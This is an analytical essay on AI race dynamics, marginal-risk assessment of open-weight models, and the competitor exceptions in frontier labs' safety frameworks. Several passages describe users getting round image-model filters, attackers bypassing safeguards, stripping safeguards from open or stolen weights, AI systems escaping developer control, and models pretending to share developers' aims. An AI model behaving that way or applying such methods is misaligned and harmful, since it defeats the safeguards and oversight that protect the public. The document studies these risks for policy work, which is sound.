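Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this kind of interaction into a mathematical model. The journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
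3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels do not matter.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

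The model's Nash equilibrium is the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 know neither their own capability nor each other's, a team's expected payoff is its chance of winning times its safety level. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5.

Suppose both teams have slipped to a safety level of 0.9, where each expects a payoff of 0.45. A team that cuts its level to 0.8 raises its chance of winning to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.48, so it has a reason to cut, and so does its rival. They stop cutting at 0.5, where each expects 0.25. A team that went to 0.4 would win more often but expect only 0.24, because its AI would fail too often. Competing has halved each team's expected payoff, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

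The general formula comes from the same trade-off. With *n* teams, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε/*n* to the risk of disaster, from cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If this value exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions.

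The result depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only the precautions its lead allows. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader sets its safety level at 0.2, because the second team could then overtake it only by dropping its own precautions to zero. This leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, the leader can choose complete safety.

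The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

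Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and so does a higher µ, because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions. More teams usually increase the danger, except when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous can be reconciled with the history of the missile gap, where better intelligence showed that the United States had no need to rush. The United States had falsely believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, while teams in the model have no false beliefs, since they know either the capabilities or the correct odds. A leader in the model also becomes safer when it discovers that it is far ahead, as Belfield and Ruhl would have wished the United States to do.

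Several assumptions make the race in the model so dangerous. The first team to finish takes the whole prize, and only its AI can cause a disaster. Teams choose their precautions once, and every precaution slows them down. Real AI companies release one model after another, sell them side by side and can read each other's published policies. A company in third place can also cause a catastrophe. The race model is therefore relevant to the strategic argument about who leads, but offers little support for the claim that a particular release adds no risk.

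The paper suggests that teams might agree to take more care than they would at the equilibrium, but it does not work out what happens if one team commits alone. Suppose, in the two-team example, that one team convincingly promises full precautions before the other chooses its safety level. The rival can then win often without taking large risks, and does best with a safety level of about 0.82. It wins two-thirds of the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. Even the team that made the promise gains, because its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

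This depends on the rival responding. If the rival keeps its safety level at 0.5 whatever the first team does, full precautions reduce the chance of disaster only to about 44%, and the careful team's payoff falls to 0.125. A team that wanted only to prevent a disaster would then do slightly better with a safety level of 0.83, which would lower the chance to about 43% because the team would beat its reckless rival more often. So even in this case the strategic argument justifies some cut in precautions, but only a limited one. If the careful team matched its rival's safety level, the chance of disaster would return to 50%.

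## 2023 to 2024: measuring the risk a model adds to what is already available

Williams could stipulate that another chemist would take the job if George refused it, but an AI developer who says that the harm would happen anyway has to estimate how much of that harm would occur without its model. Researchers worked out a method for making this estimate in 2023 and 2024, while arguing about open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download.

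### The argument over open models

People who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, trace concern about these risks through several releases. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce disinformation, so it released successively larger versions over nine months, and found no evidence of misuse in that time. In August 2022 Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, and users soon got round its filters to make pornography, including images that resembled real people. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a licence. The weights leaked almost at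 once, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to complain.

A model that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if a web search turns up the same description, yet critics of open release often pointed to what the models could do. Some of the same researchers had therefore proposed judging open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies" in an earlier policy brief, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts. They called the difference marginal risk.

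Kapoor and colleagues turned the proposal into six steps, which an analyst works through separately for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Present evidence of what open models add, given the existing risk and defences.
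5. Assess how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against a six-step framework for assessing the risk that open models add to existing technology. They found the analysis incomplete in six. Most of the studies defined the threat clearly, but four offered no evidence for the fourth step, which is to show how much risk open models add. A study of biological weapons, for example, did not compare open models with information already on the internet, or ask how easily people could bypass the safeguards on closed models. A study of disinformation showed that language models made propaganda cheaper to write, but Kapoor and colleagues objected that propagandists probably spend far more on distributing it.

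The one complete study concerned computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. It found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums examined. It traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion and explained how a surge of them would burden the people who search such material to identify real victims.

Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. Their result therefore gives limited support to either side, because a study may fail to show an added risk that does exist. Some of the 25 authors also worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

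They then did two preliminary analyses of their own. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for tools that find security flaws in software, because attackers had used automated tools for years, closed models could do similar work, and defenders could use models to find and fix the flaws first. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and others with no expertise could then use the adapted model on an ordinary laptop or phone, far more easily than they could use photo-editing software.

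The first of these judgments rested on Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption has held up poorly. By late 2026 a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was warning that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

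Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the six steps as a complete way to decide on a release. The steps do not weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing the model and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. In a footnote, the paper also excludes scenarios in which AI takes over.

### How the US government used the idea

In October 2023 a presidential executive order required the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), prepared the report and recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor these models but not restrict them (NTIA, 2024).

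Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and many others had urged the agency to look at marginal risk. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Open-weight models pose more of it than closed models do.
- Large models pose more of it than smaller models or other technologies, such as search engines.
- Future open models would add it to the risk from open models that people can already download.

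NTIA admitted that it had little evidence about risks that met all three. Researchers mostly study models after their release, so evidence for a restriction might arrive too late to impose one. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if someone could perfectly predict what future models could do. NTIA's case for leaving open models unrestricted was therefore a judgment about who should bear the burden of proof. A safety case puts that burden on the developer, who has to show that the system is safe.

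NTIA was also answering a different question from the one a developer faces. It wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for closed ones with a similar balance of risks and benefits. A new model that would be equally dangerous in open or closed form has no marginal risk under NTIA's first condition, even though keeping it off the market altogether might prevent many attacks. NTIA itself warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an equally unsafe open model.

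### A worked example

A developer deciding whether to release a model, open or closed, needs the broader measure of marginal risk, which is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. Suppose that 90 people misuse a new model, and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident. If the developer had withheld the model, 80 of them would have used a rival's model with the same risk, and the other ten would have given up. The expected number of incidents is 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 with the release and 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 without it. The release therefore adds only 0.1 expected incidents, although the model is involved in all 0.9.

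The same arithmetic can make a developer doubt the value of its own safeguards. If filters stop half of the 90 people, incidents involving the new model fall from 0.9 to 0.45. But 40 of the 45 people stopped can turn to the rival's model, so the total falls only from 0.9 to 0.85. A developer whose filters are expensive or drive away customers could use this result to argue for weaker ones.

That argument holds only if the 80 people would have used the rival's model "to the same effect". They would not have done so if it cost more, were harder to use, had better safeguards or required more skill. Each row of the table after the first makes one of these changes to the original example.

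| Change | Expected incidents with the release | Without it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Price: the new model is so cheap that each person makes three attempts instead of one | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Ease of use: another 30 people misuse the new model who could not have set up the rival's | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Safeguards: the rival's safeguards would have stopped half of the 80 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
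| Skill: only 20 of the 80 have the skill to get the same help from the rival's model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Safeguards that stop half of all attackers are a realistic case. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* noted that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

A developer whose model is only slightly better than anything else available also can't assume that its marginal risk is small. If the new model raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and the rival's model does not, the expected number of incidents with the release is 1.8 and the marginal risk is 1.0. The new model is twice as useful to attackers as before, but it adds ten times as much risk.

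### Substitutes take time

Attackers may have to wait before they can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Suppose the 90 people in the example would cause 0.9 incidents a year with the new model, and the rival's model comes out six months later. The release adds 0.45 incidents in the first half of the year, when nobody has a substitute, and 0.05 in the second. The marginal risk over the year is therefore 0.5 incidents, five times what it would be if the rival's model were already out.

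Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this delay mathematically and separately for different groups of people. If members of a group find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that one of them still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). If the new model would increase their ability by *q*, its release adds an average of *q* × *e*^(−λ*t*) to what they can do at that point.

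Commey's illustrative rate at which sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, find a substitute is 0.95 per year, which means an average wait of about a year. They can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. After one year, 39% of them would still lack a substitute, so the release adds 39% of *q*. Opportunistic attackers rarely look for substitutes, so their rate is close to zero and the release adds almost the whole of *q*. The ten people in the example who would have given up are probably of this kind. A developer who argues that determined attackers have other options may be right, but may still overlook the opportunistic attackers, whom the release would help most.

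Defenders also have to wait for a substitute if the developer withholds the model. Commey sets the rate at which they find one at 0.7, so half of them would still have none after a year. On these figures, withholding the model holds defenders back more than it does sophisticated attackers. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. With a rate of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, the release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' abilities as to the defenders' after one year.

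Commey compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best overall in 18% of them, and releasing its weights with safeguards was best in 44%. But the share for control ranged from 8% to 32%, depending on how widely the assumptions could vary. The results suggest what a developer should measure, starting with how soon each group would find a substitute, but the percentages are not probabilities that a real release is wise.

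Commey also defends safeguards that users can remove from an open model, because they may still deter someone acting on impulse, even though a sophisticated attacker will remove them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once a professional team has stripped the safeguards, it can publish the altered model for ordinary users to download, and those users then need hardly any skill. In the example's terms, an open release can allow people who would have given up to succeed, once someone else has published a stripped version.

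### What attackers use

In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Martin reports that the agency linked the low cost of these attacks to the spread of hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a company's model.

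This supports part of the substitution argument. If attackers can run the same hacking software with different models, many could probably switch when one model becomes unavailable. Illicit resale also lets people substitute a rival's closed model even if the rival would refuse them as customers.

But the NCSC's findings also expose a problem with how developers might measure substitution. The agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave the typical attacker no new capability. The change was that the agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run on many targets at once. A developer that compared its model with rivals' models only on capability might conclude that its release added no risk. But if its model was cheaper, attacks could still increase, as in the table row where each person makes three attempts.

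Attackers do not always choose open models. Semafor cites a *New York Times* report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using mostly closed AI to plan attacks. According to research that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, people who make nonconsensual sexual images have relied heavily on open models. The choice seems to depend on the task, so a finding about hackers is weak evidence about terrorists or people who make such images.

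These reports all describe use, and none shows what the same people would have done if the model they used had never been released. A developer needs to know that to estimate the "80 out of 90" in the example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

### Where substitution does not apply

The calculation changes if the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose five developers each run a system with an independent 2% chance of escaping its developer's control. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. With four developers it would be about 7.8%. The fifth developer adds about 1.8 percentage points, nearly all of its own 2%, because an escape by its system would not replace an escape by another.

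The failures might not be independent. If all five developers train their models in similar ways, the same hidden flaw could affect every system. The chance of at least one failure would then be lower than 9.6%, but several systems might fail together. A developer that declines to sell its model still runs this risk if it keeps using the model internally.

The researchers who developed methods for assessing marginal risk mostly left out loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues excluded it in a footnote. Tse and colleagues do not cover it because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes loss of control more likely than keeping them private. That is a reason not to single out open models, but it does not show that another powerful model, open or closed, adds no risk.

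Theft is another case where attackers cannot simply switch to a rival's model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a thief who stole a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and a rival's filtered service is a poor substitute for an unfiltered copy, so the thief could gain something no rival offers to the public. The substitution argument would apply only if the thief could just as easily steal an equally good model from another developer, which a developer with weak security cannot assume. According to the report, there were no known, publicly confirmed thefts of this kind as of December 2025, but data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

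A release can also add risk by speeding up a race, the danger Armstrong and colleagues studied. Suppose the fifth developer's launch leads the other four to cut their testing, which raises each one's chance of losing control from 2% to 3%. The chance of at least one failure is then 13.2%, compared with 7.8% if the fifth developer had stayed out. Its marginal risk is about 5.5 percentage points, more than twice the 2% risk from its own system. The definition of marginal risk covers this effect as long as "risk with the release" includes how rivals respond. A developer that counts only attackers who would have switched models will miss it.

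### How researchers use the idea now

Comparing new models with existing ones has become common well beyond the debate on open weights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that organisations increasingly rely on marginal risk to decide how much risk to accept, but use different baselines, ranging from human performance to their peers' latest models.

Tse and colleagues, who work for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, use the comparison to decide how much testing an open model needs. They recommend the most intensive tests and an outside audit for a model more capable than the best closed ones, and lighter checks for one well below that level. They also recommend that developers retrain the model as a skilled attacker would and test how dangerous it becomes, as OpenAI did with its own open-weight model in 2025. Without this step, a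 developer compares rival models with a safeguarded version of its own, which is not the version attackers use. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available.

Other researchers object to using marginal risk as a rule for release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many small increases can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with others can be a useful measurement. But it calls letting the comparison decide whether to release an open model "a slippery slope", because each release raises the baseline for the next.

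Measuring marginal risk does not require adopting a relative standard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the harm that hackers would do anyway from the harm that AI adds, and compares the added harm with a fixed acceptable range. By its provisional estimates for June 2026, the added harm from the most advanced models exceeded that range when companies offered them to the public through an API, even with strong safeguards, and clearly fell below it only when use was internal. The estimates use assumed scenarios, which the paper proposes to replace with historical data and audits of how well safeguards work.

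## 2023 to 2024: the first company safety frameworks and their exceptions for rivals

While researchers were working out how to measure the risk a model adds, the leading AI companies were writing down what they would do if a model became dangerous. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. If one company stops because its safeguards aren't ready, a rival may carry on, and the three companies dealt with this problem differently.

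### If-then commitments

All three companies used what became known as if-then commitments. Under these commitments, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or stop until it does. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits the idea to METR, the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and the British government, among others.

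Karnofsky set out the theory in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argued that people who disagreed sharply about whether major risks from AI were close could still adopt such commitments, as long as they agreed that certain situations would call for certain safeguards. Someone who thought that AI would never help a novice build a biological weapon could accept a rule for that case and expect it never to apply.

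Supporters also liked that companies were deciding in advance. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a 2023 forum post, praised OpenAI for publicly making development and deployment depend on test results "in a prespecified way". A company that writes its rules before it has a finished model to sell will find it harder to loosen them unnoticed.

By September 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, under commitments made around a summit in Seoul. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science*. The post called this recommendation only part of the solution and proposed a treaty. A treaty could require every developer to stop at the same point, so that no company had to stop alone, as one might under a voluntary commitment.

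Some people doubted that any company would pause when a commitment required it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a later post, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done these things, or nearly, and that companies should pause as if they had made the commitment. The example suggests that people become used to warning signs that would once have alarmed them, but it does not show a company breaking a promise, because no company had made this commitment.

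### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic modelled its policy on the American biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. It placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at AI Safety Level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

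Anthropic promised to secure its systems before training a Level 3 model, well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. It would deploy such a model only if leading experts tried to extract seriously dangerous help from it and failed. If Anthropic's ability to build models outran its ability to meet these requirements, it would pause training or delay deployment. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

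The policy set out how Anthropic would keep the promise. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It would design the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, and manage its finances so it could afford to pause. If a model still passed the threshold for the next level during training, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

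The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, objected to how Anthropic defined Level 3. A model reached that level for autonomy by passing half of a set of tasks, and IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* pointed out that such a score is hard to translate into a risk to society. IAPS preferred a limit on the absolute increase in risk over a world without AI, such as a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe.

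Anthropic did address rivals, in a footnote on the baseline. It expected that it might one day relax a model's safeguards, for example because defences against biological weapons had improved or because dangerous information had become easier to find. But it would not count information that other companies' language models had made easier to find, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that a catastrophic risk from other models would not make the same risk from its own acceptable. This rules out both the comparison argument, in which a rival's model sets the standard, and the substitution argument, in which a rival's model is part of the baseline.

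The policy also had an exception for an extreme emergency. Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening" of its restrictions under these conditions:

- A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely to be imminent unless someone stopped it.
- AI would itself help to stop it.
- Anthropic consulted governments before acting, and made its case to the public as far as it could.

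This is a strategic argument, like the one Frisch and Peierls made in 1940 for a British uranium bomb. They knew almost nothing about the German programme, and a company might know as little about a rogue state's AI. The company would therefore have a practical reason to consult governments, which have intelligence services.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model rated "high" on weapons could, for example, enable someone who had taken an introductory biology course to create a biological threat. OpenAI rated each model before and after applying safeguards. It would deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that rating was "high" or below.

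OpenAI included no competitor clause. Even if a rival released a "high" model without safeguards, these rules barred OpenAI from deploying its own "high" model. OpenAI restated the rule in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (February 2025).

One sentence in OpenAI's framework might have allowed rivals' models to affect its risk ratings indirectly. It asked the preparedness team to check that the risk levels remained appropriate "given developments in frontier AI models", and to suggest updates. This most likely meant that new abilities might need new definitions. But someone could also have used the sentence to argue that an ability no longer deserved a "high" rating once several companies' models had it. They would have needed to make a written case with the evidence on both sides. OpenAI's leadership could then approve the change, even without its safety advisory group,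 unless the board overruled them.

Every voluntary framework has the same weakness, because a company can rewrite its rules instead of relying on an exception in them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's framework in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* (2023), but warned that it would work only if the company honoured its spirit. He also wanted the technical team and the advisory group to be able to veto a risky release, a power they lacked.

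Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, was more tentative. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, compared with fourfold at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. It could therefore continue development or deployment if closer testing showed that the model was still below the dangerous level.

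*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) says that Google DeepMind's plans for safeguards should take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks". It notes that strong safeguards could slow innovation and make useful abilities less accessible. A company could use this balance to argue that safeguards are not worthwhile when its rivals have none, but the announcement does not make that argument.

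Google DeepMind did not discuss safeguards that work only if other developers adopt them too until February 2025, when it added a passage on them in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). But the idea was already familiar in 2024. Mowshowitz, in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), wanted strong security against theft but saw no real point in one company having it if others with similar models had almost none, since a thief could go to the least protected company.

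The 2024 version did link one safeguard to the rest of the industry. For the lowest tier of added protection against misuse, Google DeepMind would apply "prevailing industry safeguards" where appropriate, a standard that could weaken if other companies' protections did. For the next tier up, the company would use a safety case to set a target for how well its safeguards had to work, and that target did not depend on other companies.

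Critics found little in the document that bound the company. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a forum post from the same month, criticized it because it "doesn't contain commitments". Mowshowitz called it weak and unambitious, though far better than nothing. A company that has promised little has less need for an exception for rivals, so the lack of such a clause is weaker evidence of resolve at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI.

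### Anthropic's footnote of October 2024

Anthropic replaced its policy on 15 October 2024 with version 2.0, which was stricter in some ways. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was well below two capability thresholds, one for help with weapons of mass destruction and one for automating AI research. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed them. If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards that a threshold required, or a quicker substitute that was just as good, it would withdraw the model from use. If the failure was in security against theft, it would delete the weights.

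A footnote to the rule on amending the policy provided a way out:

- **Trigger:** another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses "a serious risk for the world".
- **Reason:** the "incremental increase in risk" from Anthropic would be small.
- **Permission:** Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".
- **Duties:** Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own. It would also "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate that risk down to an acceptable level.

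There is a good case for such a clause. If a careless company has already given the public a model that helps people make weapons, Anthropic's safeguards may prevent few attacks, and a pause may only lose it customers and influence. The 2023 exception would not have covered this case, since the careless company need not be a rogue state. By publishing the footnote in advance, Anthropic also warned people that its promise had a limit. It could not use the footnote secretly, because it had to publish any change to the policy before the change took effect. The board also had to approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

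The exception applied when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, but neither condition shows that Anthropic's added risk would be small. Anthropic wrote that it "would be small" as if this followed from the rival's conduct, and did not require itself to measure that risk. A rival that is only about to pass a threshold does not yet have a model that attackers could use instead, and a rival that has passed it may be keeping the model for its own staff. In either case, Anthropic could be the first to give attackers the dangerous ability.

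The reasoning also fits the weapons threshold much better than the AI research threshold, because terrorists who want help with a weapon can switch to a rival's model. Anthropic was also concerned that models that automate AI research might pursue goals of their own, and it expected to need a strong argument about that risk. A rival's model escaping its developer's control does not make Anthropic's model less likely to escape. The footnote nevertheless applied to both thresholds.

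Anthropic set no minimum level for its safeguards and did not promise to restore them if the rival improved. The words "on track to imminently pass" create a further problem if several companies adopt the same clause. Two companies approaching a threshold could each predict that the other would cross it without adequate safeguards, and each could then lower its own, making both predictions true.

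Anthropic still used a fixed baseline to decide whether a model was dangerous. For weapons, it compared what attackers could do with the model with what they could do using the online resources available in 2023. A rival's new model could therefore change what Anthropic had to do about a dangerous model, but not whether the model counted as dangerous.

The test of the safeguards was less clear. Anthropic had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get help that greatly increased their abilities "relative to other available tools", but it did not define those tools. If they included a rival's unguarded model, the safeguards would become easier to approve each time a rival released such a model. The 2023 policy had explicitly excluded other companies' models from the baseline, but Anthropic left that sentence out of version 2.0.

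Anthropic kept the footnote unchanged in its two updates of 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. In May it decided that its Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, because it thought the few employees capable of this did not significantly affect the risk. It relaxed this safeguard without using the footnote or mentioning competitors.

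### From emergencies to ordinary competition

Version 2.0 no longer contained the emergency exception of 2023. Anthropic promised in the policy to record any differences from the previous version in a changelog, but it did not list the removed exception or the added footnote there. It introduced the changelog as the "most notable changes", so it may have considered these two minor. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic described the earlier version as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description fits the main text of version 2.0 but not the footnote.

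The two exceptions rest on different arguments. Under the 2023 exception, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions to help stop a catastrophe, after consulting governments. The 2024 footnote allowed lower safeguards if they would add little to a danger that another developer was creating, even if lowering them helped no one, and Anthropic could approach the government afterwards. The other developer also no longer had to be a "clearly bad actor", so a commercial competitor could trigger the exception by training a sufficiently capable model with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's, even without hostile intent or an emergency.

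## 2025: the competitor clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At the end of 2024, Anthropic was the only one of the three companies with an explicit exception for competition in its framework. OpenAI added one, with stricter conditions than Anthropic's, when it replaced its 2023 framework on 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind did not add an exception, but by September 2025 its reviewers could treat rivals' models as ordinary evidence about whether a release was acceptable.

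### What triggers OpenAI's clause

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold in an area if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create an unprecedented one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

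OpenAI's competitor clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI makes the substitution argument that such a system could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in the same capability area. For example, if a rival released a hacking model without comparable safeguards, the clause would not let OpenAI relax its protections against biological weapons.

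In OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the trigger is a rival releasing a high-risk system, while under the framework itself it is enough for the rival to develop one. The difference matters because attackers cannot switch to a model that a rival keeps for its own staff, unless they steal it. The framework's change log also mentions only release, so the broader wording may be careless drafting, but it is the wording of the clause itself.

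The meaning of "comparable" is also open to dispute. OpenAI compares the rival's safeguards with its own commitments, but it calls its detailed list of safeguards illustrative, not a definitive checklist. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says nobody can tell what level of assurance against misuse would be enough. If OpenAI's own standard is unclear, it is hard to say when a rival has fallen short of it.

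### The conditions

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred before lowering its safeguards. This is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which Anthropic could use even when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. If two companies both had OpenAI's clause, neither could lower its safeguards based on a prediction about the other.

OpenAI would have to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous ability and that its safeguards are too weak. OpenAI tests its own models using versions that almost never refuse dangerous requests, because attackers may find a way around the refusals. It could retrain a rival's open-weight model to behave this way, but not a closed one. It could try to get past a closed model's filters, but it could not see how well the rival watches for suspicious accounts or guards the weights. OpenAI could therefore confirm the scenario much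 more reliably for open models than for closed ones.

A benchmark score or press report about a rival should not be enough to meet this condition. But OpenAI sets no standard of evidence and does not have to check its findings with the rival or an outside evaluator.

OpenAI must assess that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Anthropic assumed in its footnote that the added risk would be small if a rival had behaved badly enough, whereas OpenAI has to check that it is. This should stop OpenAI from using the clause when its system would add to the risk from rivals' systems rather than replace it, for example if the system might escape human control.

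How strict the condition is depends on the word "meaningfully", which OpenAI doesn't quantify. OpenAI also doesn't say whether to measure an increase in risk from the original level or from the level after its last adjustment. If it tolerated a 4% increase each time and measured from the latest level, five adjustments would raise the risk by about 22%.

This condition fails only if OpenAI finds that would-be attackers are worse off with the rival's model, or that some of them would not switch to it. OpenAI therefore needs evidence about how people would behave, which is harder to get than evidence about model capabilities. It has not promised to publish this assessment.

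If OpenAI lowers its requirements under the clause, it must publicly acknowledge doing so. This is the easiest condition to check, but OpenAI does not say how soon it would make the acknowledgment, whether it would name the rival, or how much it would reveal about the safeguards it had given up.

OpenAI must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. It says it wants to avoid a race to the bottom. In the announcement, OpenAI promises only to keep safeguards "at a level more protective", without saying more protective than what, and leaves out the promise to share information.

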